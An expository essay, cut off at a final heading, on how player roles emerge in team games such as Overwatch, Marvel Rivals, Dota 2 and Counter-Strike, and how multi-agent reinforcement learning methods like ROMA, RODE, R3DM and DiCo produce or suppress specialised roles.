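In League of Legends, the rules now reward five positions, but players may take any champion into any of them. Other team games differ in how much they let players decide about roles. Overwatch divides its characters into three classes and, in its main mode, fixes how many players on a team can play each class. In Dota 2 the characters differ just as much, but no rule determines who collects the most gold. In Counter-Strike and Rocket League, teammates have the same abilities. Players of all these games talk about roles, so roles can't come only from fixed classes. It is harder to find out how well the role names match what players do.

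### Overwatch before and after the role queue

Overwatch is a shooting game that Blizzard released in 2016. Teams fight over an objective, such as a vehicle to escort, and each player controls a hero with fixed abilities. Tanks absorb damage and hold ground, supports heal, and damage heroes focus on killing opponents. Until 2019, a team of six could choose any mixture of these classes and change it during a match. Blizzard therefore designed healing as a role from the start, but players decided how many healers their team had.

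At first a team could even use the same hero several times. In *Director's Take*, a 2024 history of the game's formats, its director, Aaron Keller, recalls that a team of one Winston and five Zenyattas won the developers' first internal tournament. Zenyatta can heal teammates, and the healing from several Zenyattas added up without limit. Soon after release, Blizzard limited each team to one of each hero.

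Six players can fill three classes in 28 ways. Under the same rules, ordinary players and professionals chose very different combinations. Damage was by far the most popular class and tank the least, and Keller writes that teams with five or six damage players were not uncommon. Many professional teams instead used a line-up called GOATS, usually three tanks, three supports and no damage players. Professionals seem to have chosen classes to win, whereas players teamed with strangers chose the ones they enjoyed. Keller gives no counts for ordinary matches, so his account doesn't show how common the lopsided teams were.

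Blizzard's *Introducing Role Queue* announced in July 2019 that Overwatch players would choose a class before the system looked for teammates, and that every team would have two tanks, two damage heroes and two supports. Until then, players had 40 seconds before a match to settle on heroes, which Blizzard wrote often caused pressure and even hostility. Under the new rules, players could change heroes only within their class, and they received a separate skill rating for each class. The professional Overwatch League adopted the two-two-two limit on 25 July, though its players could still change class between maps. Blizzard Watch's *Role lock confirmed for Overwatch League* (2019) pointed out that the limit ruled out GOATS. It became permanent in ordinary matches on 1 September.

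The limit fixed how many players were in each class and who held each place for the length of a match, but it let players decide how to divide the work within a class. Keller describes how one of the two tanks could protect the teammates at the back while the other held ground or pushed forward. In 2026 Blizzard built a finer division into the game. MMOHuts' *Overwatch's Reign of Talon season hit a player-count milestone* describes these "sub-roles" as small permanent bonuses that depend on a player's hero and class.

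### Waiting for a tank

The role queue made players wait much longer because the roles they wanted to play didn't match the roles each match needed. Suppose 12 players join the queue every minute, of whom two want to play tank, six damage and four support. Without class limits, they fill one match a minute. With two-two-two, a match needs four tanks, so one can start only every two minutes. In that time, 12 damage players arrive and only four get a place. Doubling the number of players in the same proportions would double the number of matches, but two thirds of the damage players would still be left over.

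Blizzard offered players rewards for choosing tank, with little lasting effect. In October 2022, when it launched Overwatch 2, it removed one tank from each team. A five-against-five match needs two tanks, four damage players and four supports, so the players in the example could start one every minute, with two damage players left over. Waiting times fell sharply for all three classes. Keller attributes almost all of the drop to removing the tank, though Blizzard changed much else about the game at the same time.

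Since then, Blizzard has looked for rules between free choice and a fixed line-up. GamesRadar+'s *Hopes that Overwatch 2 will fully return to 6v6 matches are raised* describes a trial in which teams of six had to have one to three players in each class. This rule allowed seven of the 28 possible line-ups. In early 2025 Blizzard also made six the standard team size in Open Queue, where players choose their classes freely.

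In July 2026 Blizzard tested a narrower compromise, Flex Queue. Each team had one tank, three damage players and two supports, but one damage player at a time could switch to a tank. Flex Queue therefore allowed two line-ups, and it would use all 12 players in the example every minute. Blizzard acknowledged in that month's *Director's Take* that damage players might feel pressure to switch. A second test, Dynamic Queue, created two-two-two matches when enough tanks were available and Flex Queue matches when they were not. Keller said in a November 2026 *Director's Take* that neither test gave players what they wanted from a role queue.

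Most players still use fixed classes. Blizzard's figures for late June 2026 show that about 54 per cent of daily players played unranked five-a-side matches with a role queue and 19 per cent played unranked six-a-side matches without one, with some playing both. Blizzard says a team in Open Queue can still end up with no tanks or with six damage heroes, but it has not published how often this happens.

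### Marvel Rivals: a standard line-up without a rule

Marvel Rivals, which the Chinese company NetEase released in December 2024, has no such rule. It too has teams of six and three classes: Vanguards (tanks), Duelists (damage) and Strategists (supports). Players choose freely among them and can switch during the match. PC Gamer's *Marvel Rivals is 'not considering' a role queue* reports that the game's creative director rejected a role queue early on. In August 2025 its lead combat designer said the game still had none because it would limit players' freedom to build varied teams and lengthen waits, according to GamesRadar+'s *Marvel Rivals dev denies using EOMM*.

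Den of Geek's *Marvel Rivals' Biggest Roster Problem Isn't Mutants, It's Role Balance* complains that this freedom often leads to teams overloaded with Duelists. Match statistics give a different impression. VideoGamer's *Marvel Rivals 'Support Strike' isn't actually real, and the stats prove it* reports figures from the statistics site RivalsMeta for two seasons in spring 2025, and FRVR's *Best Team Comps in Marvel Rivals* gives figures for late November 2025 without naming their origin:

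| Vanguards–Duelists–Strategists | Share of teams, season 1.5 | Season 2 | November 2025 | Win rate, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–2–2 | 59.7% | 67.2% | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| 1–3–2 | 19.9% | 16.1% | 16.3% | 47.2% |
| 1–2–3 | 9.7% | 5.4% | 10.6% | 43.3% |
| 2–1–3 | 7.1% | 6.0% | 10.1% | 45.4% |

If six players each chose a class at random, the chance of two-two-two would be

$$\frac{6!}{2!\,2!\,2!}\cdot\frac{1}{3^6}=\frac{90}{729}\approx 0.12$$

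If players shared a preference for one class, the expected share would be even lower. The actual share is about five times as high, so players must be adjusting to one another or following a known standard.

The win rate understates these teams' advantage, because when two of them meet, one loses. If 59 per cent of teams use two-two-two and opponents meet at random, such teams must win about 60 per cent of their matches against other line-ups to reach 54 per cent overall. This doesn't prove the line-up causes the wins. A team whose members are willing to fill gaps may also cooperate better in other ways, and a team that is already losing may switch to an unusual line-up.

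The statistics also help check players' claims. In spring 2025 many Strategist players wrote on social media that they would stop healing. VideoGamer's figures for individual heroes add up to an average of 2.08 Strategists per team before this "strike" and 2.03 during it.

NetEase has influenced the mix of roles in other ways. During the first season, teams with three Strategists became common in the upper ranks. GamesRadar+'s *Marvel Rivals devs are trying to curb the triple support meta* reports that the designers changed the strength of certain heroes but still allowed the line-up.

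Marvel Rivals let teams choose their own mix of roles, as Overwatch did before 2019, yet most of its teams settled on two-two-two, the line-up that Blizzard had to impose in Overwatch. Its heroes may reward balanced teams more strongly. Many of its players may also have learned two-two-two in Overwatch and kept using it. The difference between the games may also be smaller than it seems, because the Marvel Rivals figures are counts, while Keller is relying on memory and may remember the worst Overwatch matches better than the typical ones.

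### Dota 2: who gets the gold

Dota 2, which Valve released in 2013, resembles League of Legends in its teams, lanes and sources of income. Players kill computer-controlled creatures for gold and experience, which they call farming. The 2026 paper *Computer Vision for MOBA Analytics* describes the five usual roles. The carry and the two supports have much the same jobs as their League of Legends counterparts. The mid laner gains levels early, and the offlaner contests space and starts fights.

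Players number these positions from 1 to 5, roughly by who has first claim on the farm. *Embracing AWKWARD! Real-time Adjustment of Reactive Plans Using Social Norms* (2022) calls the carry's priority a social norm and notes that supports sometimes break it to strengthen themselves. Valve now lets players queue for a position in ranked matches, but the software doesn't stop a support from taking the carry's gold.

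A hero's abilities suit some positions better than others, but they don't determine which one it plays. *Role Identification for Accurate Analysis in Dota 2* used clustering, which groups similar records without being told the categories, to find the different roles each hero can play. Even experts sometimes disagree about which role a hero is filling, according to *Role Identification in Dota 2 for More Effective Analysis of Player Performance* (2022).

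In *Modeling Individual and Team Behavior through Spatio-temporal Analysis*, Ahmad, Teng and colleagues (2019) looked at how professionals behaved in each role. They replayed two randomly chosen matches on a map and labelled what the players were doing at each stage, using nine categories such as farming, roaming and team fights. Two researchers agreed on 78 per cent of the labels. A program then compared the sequences of labels using dynamic time warping, which can match similar sequences that run at different speeds.

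One team dominated the first match. Its carries pushed forward and fought, while a carry on the losing side mostly roamed and farmed towards the end. But the four supports, two from each team, had similar sequences. In the second match, where the lead changed hands, all ten players behaved more alike, but the supports still differed from the carries. One support spent much less time farming than a carry on the same team and often roamed the map instead. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that being ahead or behind probably affects supports less than it affects carries.

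That conclusion rests on a single lopsided match, and the researchers judged similarity from the distances between points on a chart, without a statistical test. The losing team's Alchemist, a carry, was an exception, because it kept farming while teammates defended and behaved more like the carries in the closer match. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the position from that of the hero, because the supports were playing heroes with supporting abilities. A better test would follow the same hero in different positions.

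### Guild Wars 2: removing the healer

Online role-playing games usually combine fixed abilities with fixed jobs. PC Gamer's *Overwatch is fundamentally changing how matchmaking works* compares the role queue to the way these games form parties of one tank, one healer and several damage dealers. ArenaNet tried to remove this division in Guild Wars 2 (2012). Every profession had its own healing skill and could dodge attacks and revive fallen allies, so a group didn't have to wait for a healer. According to players, experienced groups often ran dungeons using only characters built for damage.

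Specialised jobs returned in 2015, when ArenaNet added raids, which are difficult fights for ten players. The expansion released before the raids had given the ranger profession a specialisation with strong group healing. Some raid bosses attack whoever has the most toughness, a defensive attribute, so a group can choose its tank through equipment. Groups also began assigning players to give nearby allies bonuses that make them act faster or recover their skills sooner.

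The bonuses fit Amir and colleagues' theory well. One player can keep such a bonus active on several allies, and a second player who provides the same bonus adds little, so the group benefits mainly from the best single effort. Harder fights also made healing more valuable. But ArenaNet introduced the raids and the new specialisations within weeks of each other, so the timing can't show whether the difficulty or the new abilities brought the jobs back. The evidence is the game's rules and players' accounts of how groups organise, neither of which measures how much worse a raid group would do without these jobs.

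### Counter-Strike: jobs without classes

Counter-Strike has no classes. In each round, five attackers try to plant a bomb at one of two sites and five defenders try to stop them. The teams change sides at half-time. Players on the same side buy weapons and grenades from the same list, with money they earn during the match. Like the guards with two gates, the defenders do badly if they all stand at one site. The AWP, a powerful sniper rifle, also costs much more than an ordinary rifle, which discourages a team from buying five.

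Professional Counter-Strike teams have named jobs. The AWPer snipes, the entry fragger goes in first, the lurker plays alone, away from the team, the support throws grenades to help teammates, and the anchor holds a site. Some role names come more from writers than from players. rdy.gg's *Roles in Counter-Strike* traces a newer set to the statistics site HLTV, which began choosing all-star teams in 2022 and wanted line-ups that would make sense in practice. The entry fragger became the "opener" and the lurker became the "closer".

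Kuzhii and Furgala (2025), in *Feature Engineering for Role Assessment in Counter-Strike 2*, used HLTV's scores for 189 professionals on eight maps. The cleaned data had 1,418 records, each covering one player on one map. Average scores for sniping and for getting the first kill of a round did not differ significantly between maps. Five other scores did, and the score for grenade use differed most. They infer that sniping and getting the first kill are stable parts of a player's style.

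The averages describe the role structure and don't show whether each player kept the same role. If every team used one sniper on each map but kept changing who it was, the average sniping score would stay the same. Finding out who filled each role would require following each player from map to map. Kuzhii and Furgala also define the roles by the scores themselves, for instance by calling players with high sniping scores snipers, so their data isn't independent evidence that the roles exist.

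Their definition of lurkers fits the data poorly. They describe lurkers as players who often win rounds as the last survivor but seldom avenge a teammate's death, and treat these two skills as opposites. Yet their own table shows a positive correlation of 0.29 between the two scores, meaning that players who were better at one tended to be slightly better at the other.

Fitsner (2025), in *Exploring clustering algorithms on spatial data in video games*, gave a clustering program only data on players' positions from an earlier version of Counter-Strike. The program found four styles of play on each side, and these depended more on the player and the type of round than on the map. This is useful evidence because the program had no role names to influence the grouping. But clustering programs can also divide a continuous range of styles into groups, so the four styles may not be four separate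 jobs.

In *Classifying play styles in online multiplayer video games*, Otte (2026) collected 2,972 maps from professional matches in the second half of 2025 and trained programs to predict players' listed roles. The measures included how far a player stood from the team's centre and how much the player's favourite areas differed from the team's. Otte compared players only with their own teammates, so that a generally aggressive team would not appear to consist of five openers. Measures of where players were at different stages of a round were the most useful for predicting roles. But the role labels came from a database of positions, so some of this success may reflect how its compilers assigned the labels.

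### Rocket League: everyone takes a turn

Rocket League comes closest to a game where every player is the same. Two teams, usually of three, use cars to knock a large ball into a goal. Car bodies differ slightly in shape, but all cars have the same top speed and can do the same things. The rules do not assign a goalkeeper.

Coaches and experienced players teach *rotation*. One player challenges for the ball, a second stays close enough to continue the attack, and a third covers the goal. After the challenge, the first player drives back behind the others, and each teammate moves up a place. A car that has just attacked is often out of position and short of boost, the fuel for extra speed, so changing places saves time. Players therefore switch among the same three jobs every few seconds.

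With perfect rotation, the Jensen-Shannon divergence would be 0 over the whole match but at its maximum at any one moment. Coaching advice is weaker evidence than actual play, and real teams may rotate unevenly or leave a cautious player at the back. Recorded matches could settle this because they contain every car's position. A researcher could label each player's job from the order of the cars between the ball and their own goal, then measure how long each player keeps the same job.

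### Comparing rules within one game

Comparing these games doesn't establish that fixed classes produce lasting roles and equal abilities produce rotation. Counter-Strike has specialist snipers although anyone can buy the rifle. Rocket League's players take turns, but its matches also differ from Counter-Strike's in team size, speed and the risk of leaving a position, any of which could explain the rotation. The evidence is also uneven. Marvel Rivals has counts of line-ups from ordinary players, the Dota 2 study covers twenty performances by professionals, and the Counter-Strike studies measure styles within teams that train together. Class counts don't show whether two tanks divide their work, and data on positions may miss who gets the gold.

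Changing one rule within a game avoids many of these problems. Fairgate Report's *Overwatch 6v6 Role Queue Returns December 8* (2026) reports that Blizzard will run a ranked six-a-side mode with two-two-two for four weeks from 8 December 2026, alongside the existing six-a-side mode with free choice. Both modes will have the same hero adjustments. Keller wants to find out how many people play the existing mode for its flexible roles and how many for its team size. Blizzard's *Director's Take* from early 2026 offers a hint, noting that Open Queue was about as popular a year after teams grew from five to six as it had been before, though its popularity has risen since.

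Players will choose their own queue, so people who dislike fixed classes will probably gather in the open mode. Blizzard could reduce this selection bias by comparing the same players in both modes. If it also published the line-ups that teams choose in the open mode, we could see whether Overwatch players, after seven years of role queues, now settle on two-two-two by themselves.

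## How training methods produce or suppress roles

Researchers can change how a team of artificial players learns without changing the game. The same game may produce specialists under one training method and identical players under another. Some methods make it hard for players to divide their work even when the game rewards it. Others reward players for having different roles, whether or not the game does.

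### One network for the whole team

Many researchers train a whole team with one shared network. This *parameter sharing* reduces the experience needed, because whatever one agent does helps to train all of them. In the *ROMA* experiments on StarCraft, teams that shared a network learned faster than teams that didn't. But a network always gives the same action probabilities for the same observation. If two cooks observe exactly the same kitchen, a shared network can't assign one to fetch and the other to serve. At best, it can have each cook choose between the tasks at random, with the same probabilities for both.

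Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show how costly this can be. In their example, an even number $n$ of agents each choose 0 or 1, once. The team earns 1 if the first half of the agents choose 0 and the second half choose 1, or the other way round. Every other combination earns nothing. Agents with separate policies can earn 1 every time. If they all share a policy that chooses 0 with probability $\theta$, their expected reward is

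$$J(\theta)=2\,\theta^{n/2}(1-\theta)^{n/2}$$

The score is highest at $\theta=1/2$, where it equals $2/2^n$ of the best possible score. That is one half for two agents, one eighth for four, and 1/512 for ten.

The loss is this steep because the game specifies which agents must act alike. Four agents can split evenly in six ways, but only two of those splits earn a reward. If every even split did, four agents with a shared policy would earn $6/16$ on average, and ten would still earn about a quarter. A shared policy therefore loses much less when there are only two jobs and anyone can do either. But when every player needs a different job, the score again shrinks exponentially with the number of players, even if it doesn't matter who does which job, as in the earlier example of five players and five jobs.

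Kuba and colleagues also compared shared and separate networks on simulated robots, with each agent controlling part of the body. The shared networks learned worse policies, and the gap was larger with six agents than with two. This agrees with the direction of the result but doesn't test the formula, since moving a robot is very different from making a one-off choice between 0 and 1.

### Why labels often aren't enough

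The simplest remedy is to add a label to each agent's input, such as "agent 1" or "agent 2". A large enough network could then represent a different policy for every agent. Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *HyperMARL*, tested whether agents learn to use such labels. They built one game that rewards agents for choosing different actions and another that rewards them for choosing the same one. Each lasted ten steps, and the agents observed everyone's earlier actions. A record like this helps identical agents only if each can tell which of the actions was its own. The average rewards over ten training runs were as follows:

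| Agents | Different actions: separate networks | Shared | Shared with labels | Same action: separate networks | Shared | Shared with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

With 16 agents, labels roughly doubled the shared network's reward in the first game, but only to a fifth of what separate networks earned. In the second game, labels made the shared network worse, and separate networks did worst.

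Tessera and colleagues attribute the trouble with labels to conflicting updates. A learning algorithm repeatedly updates the network's weights in the direction that should raise the reward, called the *gradient*. Suppose two cooks observe the same kitchen and differ only in their labels. The first cook's experience produces updates that make fetching more likely in that kitchen, while the second's produces updates that make it less likely. These updates mostly change the same weights, so they partly cancel out.

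The researchers measured this conflict and found that the agents' gradients tended to point in opposing directions. When they removed the observations and gave the network only the labels, the conflict nearly disappeared and the team earned more reward in the game of different actions, even though each agent had less information. This is good evidence that mixing labels with observations was the problem, at least in these small tests. The networks had a single layer and trained for only 10,000 steps, so longer training might have narrowed the gaps.

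Few games can be played without observing anything, so Tessera and colleagues kept the observations but processed them separately from the labels. In HyperMARL, a *hypernetwork*, a network that produces the weights of another network, receives only agent $i$'s label $e^i$ and outputs the weights $\theta^i$ of that agent's policy. The policy then receives only the observation. With $\psi$ for the hypernetwork's own weights, the gradient is

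$$\nabla_\psi J=\sum_i \nabla_\psi h_\psi(e^i)\,Z_i$$

where $h_\psi$ is the hypernetwork and $Z_i$ is the average change that agent $i$'s experience suggests for its own policy. The algorithm therefore averages out the noise in each agent's experience before combining it with the others'. All agents still train the same hypernetwork, but it can give them similar or different policies.

In Dispersion, a game in which four agents collect scattered food, this partly shared design matched separate networks in both reward and diversity of behaviour, while shared networks with labels struggled to specialise. Across 22 scenarios with up to 30 agents, the design was competitive with six other methods.

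### Separate networks and the order of learning

Separate networks let each agent learn its own job, but agents that change at the same time can undo each other's progress. Kuba and colleagues illustrate this with two agents that each choose a number and earn the product of the two. Their choices vary randomly around averages that start at −0.25 and 0.25, so the expected reward is about −0.06. Either agent could increase the expected reward by moving alone, the first by raising its average or the second by lowering its own. But if both move by 1, the largest step the example allows, the averages become 0.75 and −0.75, and the expected reward falls to about −0.56.

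The result is very different if the agents learn in turn. The first agent moves its average to 0.75. The second then does better by raising its own, and moves to 1.25. The expected reward becomes $0.75\times1.25\approx0.94$. Changing at the same time can also cause trouble for two cooks who both notice that nobody is serving, since they may both stop fetching.

Kuba and colleagues therefore update the agents one at a time, in a new random order each round, and take account of the changes already made. They prove that an idealised version of this procedure never lowers the team's reward. In their robot tests, a practical version did better than standard methods that gave each agent its own network but updated them all at once. Keeping the same order throughout training reduced the final reward, particularly with six agents. These methods don't explicitly encourage roles, but they make it easier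 for separate agents to settle into different behaviour when that increases the team's reward.

### ROMA: a role vector for each agent

Other researchers have built roles into the training. They usually test their methods on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of small battles. Each agent controls one unit, sees only the area around that unit, and can move, stop or attack a particular enemy. The game's built-in AI controls the enemies.

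The usual starting point is QMIX, a method in which each agent estimates the value of each of its possible actions. During training, a second network combines these estimates into a value for the whole team. The team's value never falls when an individual estimate rises, so each agent can choose the action with its own highest estimate. The agents normally share one network for making their estimates.

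ROMA, from 2020, gives each agent a role in the form of three numbers. A network called the role encoder takes the agent's current observation and outputs a bell-shaped distribution, from which the program draws the three numbers. A second network turns them into the weights of the agent's own action network. Agents with similar numbers therefore act alike and learn from each other's experience, while agents with different numbers can behave differently. The training minimises

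$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{TD}+\lambda_I\mathcal{L}_I+\lambda_D\mathcal{L}_D$$

The first term is the usual QMIX error in predicting the team's reward. The second, $\mathcal{L}_I$, is low when an agent's role can be inferred from what it has seen and done, which discourages roles from changing with every new observation. The third, $\mathcal{L}_D$, pushes each pair of agents towards either similar roles or clearly different behaviour. The weights $\lambda_I$ and $\lambda_D$ were 0.0001 and 0.01.

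In a battle between ten identical Marines and eleven enemies, the Marines' roles first depended on their positions, as the team spread into an arc so that more of them could fire at once. A few steps later, the roles depended on health, with the healthiest Marines moving forward and the injured ones firing from behind. The team thus had a role structure, but a Marine changed roles whenever it was badly hurt.

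Another battle, MMM2, has three types of unit, including one Medivac that can heal the others. The differences agents learned under ROMA largely matched these types, which StarCraft's designers had already built into the game. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average dissimilarity was 0.96 between agents of different types and 0.08 between agents of the same type.

ROMA outperformed QMIX and several other methods on standard and specially built maps. It also beat a version of QMIX with about as many weights, so its size doesn't explain the gain. Without the two role terms, ROMA never won on MMM2 and did worse than QMIX on two of the three maps in that comparison. The gain therefore depended on explicitly training agents to have distinct roles, not just on giving them role vectors.

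### RODE: roles as sets of actions

*RODE* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) builds roles from actions instead of agents. It trains a network to predict an agent's next observation and the team's reward from the agent's current observation, the agent's action and its teammates' actions. In doing so, the network learns to describe each action by 20 numbers that reflect its effects. After 50,000 steps of play, a clustering program groups actions with similar effects, and each group becomes a role.

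A second network, the role selector, then chooses a role for each agent, usually every five steps. The agent may use only the actions in that role's group until the next choice. Training adjusts both the choice of roles and the choice of actions within them to increase the team's reward. Nothing in the objective rewards agents for having different roles, but the researchers set the number of groups themselves. They used three when the enemies were all of one type, five when the types were mixed and two when there was a single enemy.

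On the map Corridor, six Zealots face 24 Zerglings. The program found separate groups of actions for moving towards the enemy, moving away and attacking. All six agents began the battle in the same role, which took them to the edge of the map. This isn't yet a division of labour by the definition used earlier, because no agent's behaviour complements another's. One agent then drew most of the enemies away and died while its teammates fought the rest. This decoy had a distinct job in the ordinary sense, even though all six agents had started with the same set of actions.

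In the 2020 version of their paper, Wang and colleagues report that their method, RODE, had the best results on ten of SMAC's 14 maps. The published version, *RODE* (Wang et al., 2021), reports nine. On easy maps, RODE generally needed more experience than other methods. Its agents won half of their battles on a new map with three times as many agents, without further training of their policies.

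The researchers then removed parts of the method to see which mattered. The advantage over QMIX disappeared when every role could use all actions, and also when they grouped the actions at random. So most of RODE's gain came from giving agents a short list of related actions to explore, which would help even a team whose members all chose the same role.

### R3DM: roles that predict what comes next

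Goel, Omama and colleagues (2025), in *R3DM*, argue that earlier methods rely too much on what agents have already done. Their example is two drones that must put out two fires. If both have observed much the same things so far, a method that infers roles from the past will tend to give them the same role and send them to the same fire. R3DM therefore trains roles to be informative about what an agent will do next.

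The method converts each agent's history of observations and actions into a list of numbers. A clustering program sorts the agents into a fixed number of roles, and training moves the role descriptions of agents in the same cluster closer together and those of agents in different clusters further apart. This part comes from an earlier method, ACORM.

R3DM then adds an *intrinsic reward*, a training bonus with two parts, to the game's reward. The first part is larger when an agent's role makes its action probabilities differ from their average over all the roles in the team. The second is larger when knowing the agent's role improves the prediction of its next observation. The total reward at each step is $r^t+\alpha r^t_{\text{int}}$, where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the bonus. The resulting policy depends on both the agent's history and its role.

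The bonus rewards drones for enlarging any difference that arises between them, but it doesn't remove the original symmetry. Two drones with identical histories would still have the same chance of each role unless their input also included labels. R3DM also looks only one step ahead. Looking two steps ahead brought no clear improvement, and longer predictions made the results worse, probably because their errors accumulated.

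Goel and colleagues report that R3DM's win rates on difficult SMAC maps were up to 20 per cent higher than those of other methods. On one map, a Stalker lured three enemy Zealots away while its teammates split into two groups and attacked the rest. The researchers also tested R3DM on SMACv2, a newer version with random unit types and starting positions. In five-against-five battles, its win rates were mostly similar to ACORM's. In ten-against-eleven battles, it did slightly better with two of the three armies, but no method made much progress.

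The researchers have to choose R3DM's number of roles in advance. On the one map where they tested this choice, teams with two to eight roles had statistically indistinguishable final results, though teams with three roles learned fastest. The number chosen is therefore poor evidence of how many jobs the battle contains.

### Setting the amount of difference

Another approach is to fix how different the agents must be and let them work out what to do with the difference. Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call theirs Diversity Control (DiCo). Each agent's policy is the sum of a part that all agents share, $\pi_h$, and an individual part, $\pi_{h,i}$:

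$$\pi_i(o)=\pi_h(o)+\frac{\mathrm{SND}_{\text{des}}}{\widehat{\mathrm{SND}}}\,\pi_{h,i}(o)$$

Here $\widehat{\mathrm{SND}}$ is the System Neural Diversity of the individual parts, and $\mathrm{SND}_{\text{des}}$ is the diversity the researcher wants. Suppose that, for every observation, the shared part tells two robots to push with a force of 0.2, and their individual parts add 0.5 and −0.1. The individual parts are 0.6 apart. If the researcher asks for a diversity of 1.2, the program doubles them, so the robots push with forces of 1.2 and 0. If the researcher asks for 0, both robots push with 0.2, as they would with an ordinary shared network.

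DiCo adds no bonus for being different, so the agents still learn only from the game's reward. This makes it a useful test of whether more diversity would increase that reward. Bettini and colleagues tried it on a game of tag with two chasers and one escapee. Without a constraint, the chasers reached a diversity of about 0.3 and both ran after the escapee. When the researchers fixed the diversity at 0.3, the reward stayed the same. At 0.6, the reward almost doubled, and the chasers learned to cut off the escapee's routes and close in from two sides. The unconstrained chasers were free to take different roles and would have earned more reward by doing so, but they hadn't learned to.

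In Dispersion, which Tessera and colleagues also used, four agents with no diversity moved as a group from one piece of food to the next. Unconstrained agents separated, but at the end of training two of them still sometimes went for the same piece. Agents whose diversity was fixed at a high level learned to take one piece each, and did so faster. In another task, which the researchers expected to favour similar behaviour, training improved when they limited the agents to less diversity than the agents developed without constraints.

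The researcher has to choose DiCo's diversity target, and a poor choice can create differences that serve no purpose. Bettini and colleagues showed this with robots that all had to reach the same goal. Because the robots had to differ, they learned different ways of getting there, even though diversity was a disadvantage. DiCo also needs actions that vary continuously, such as forces, so it can't be applied directly to SMAC's choice between moving and attacking.

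### What a discovered role proves

The robots with a common goal show that roles in a trained team aren't enough evidence that the game requires them. The same is true of teams trained with ROMA and R3DM, because their objectives encourage distinct roles. Part of R3DM's bonus resembles the Jensen-Shannon divergence, since both compare action probabilities with an average, so a high divergence among R3DM's agents would partly show that the bonus had worked.

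A higher win rate is better evidence, because the bonus doesn't count towards it. But the opponents in such comparisons also matter, and QMIX turned out to be much stronger than its early results suggested. Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, left its basic design alone and adjusted its training settings. They used a different optimiser (the routine that turns gradients into changes of weights), let the agents explore for longer on some maps, and enlarged the network on others. The table gives the win rates on the three maps where RODE had reported its largest advantages:

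| Map | QMIX before tuning | QMIX tuned for each map | QMIX with common settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against 3 and 6 | 3% | 93% | 75% |
| 6 Hydralisks against 8 Zealots | 0% | 93% | 84% |

The tuned agents had no role vectors, no role selector and no bonus for differing from one another. Their success shows that a team can win these battles without a training method that builds in roles. The agents may still have played roles, since they could take different jobs when they observed different things.

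It also doesn't show that tuned QMIX is better than RODE, because Hu and colleagues didn't test RODE or ROMA. The amount of training may have differed too. Wang and colleagues counted RODE's victories after two million steps, whereas Hu and colleagues' setup could collect ten million in nine hours. Goel and colleagues say that results from different versions of SMAC aren't comparable.

SMAC may also be a poor benchmark for measuring the benefits of roles, since Mieczkowski and colleagues found little specialisation in StarCraft battles. Tessera and colleagues similarly classify SMAX, a simplified StarCraft-style benchmark, as a game where agents need to behave similarly. Role methods could still help in these games by making agents explore more widely, as RODE's restricted action sets did.

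The comparisons in *R3DM* are fairer than comparisons across papers because Goel and colleagues ran QMIX and five newer methods themselves. When they removed the part of R3DM that keeps the role descriptions distinct, it did worse but still beat ACORM. The bonus therefore accounts for much of the improvement, but it encourages both exploration and distinct roles, and this test doesn't separate the two effects.

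A more direct test is to move agents between roles and see whether their behaviour changes. *ExRole* (2026), a method that derives roles for language-model agents from records of team behaviour, was tested this way on questions that require several facts. The experiment varied which agent held which role and who spoke first, without further training, and found that behaviour depended on the role rather than the agent. Agents in the Researcher role had a search rate of 96.6 per cent, compared with 85.8 for Analysts and 61.3 for Verifiers. The distance between the action patterns of different roles was at least 48 times the distance between those of different agents in the same role.

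On 200 questions from each benchmark, these teams did better than versions of the same system that had a single agent or no roles, which is evidence that the roles were useful as well as real. The teams still scored below the strongest systems trained specifically to search for answers.

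## When one job pays less than the others

With a shared reward, the decoy that died in a StarCraft battle earned as much as the teammates it saved. But when players care about their own scores, a job the team needs may earn them less than the others would. In League of Legends, for example, support players leave the gold to the carry. If everyone insists on a more rewarding job, nobody does the necessary one and the team loses.

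### A river that somebody has to clean

Researchers often study this problem with Cleanup, a game from *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018). Five agents move around a grid with an apple field in one part and a river in another. An agent earns one point for each apple it collects. Waste builds up in the river and slows apple growth, and above a certain level no apples grow at all. The game starts with waste just above that level, so agents can't collect apples until one of them cleans the river. Cleaning earns no points, and agents can't pick apples while they are at the river.

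A version with two players and one decision shows the problem. Suppose Ann and Ben each choose to clean or to pick, and a picker collects six apples if the other player cleans. The table gives Ann's reward, first when the players keep their own apples and then when they share all apples equally.

| | Ben cleans | Ben picks |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cleans | 0; 0 | 0; 3 |
| Ann picks | 6; 3 | 0; 0 |

If the players keep their own apples, Ann never gains by cleaning. She earns 6 by picking when Ben cleans, and nothing in either job when Ben picks. Ben is in the same position, so both are likely to pick and leave the river dirty. If they share, Ann's best choice is always the job that Ben isn't doing. Sharing removes the conflict, so they only have to settle who does what, like the two cooks.

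In the full game, an agent can clean for a while and then walk to the apples, so a lone cleaner may earn something. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a variant of Cleanup by telling some language-model agents to care about the group and others to care only about themselves. A single cooperative agent among four selfish ones earned more than a selfish agent in a group with no cooperators, because without cleaning there was nothing to eat. But an agent whose four partners were all cooperative did better by being selfish. Agents are therefore tempted to let someone else clean, and a group may end up with one cleaner when it needs two or three.

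Cleaning is also hard to learn, because it brings no immediate reward and the apples that grow later may go to others. Hughes and colleagues' standard agents, which learned only from their own apples, failed to cooperate. Agents did better when the training also penalised them for earning more than the others, since a picker could then reduce its penalty by helping the others to eat.

### Teams that share their apples

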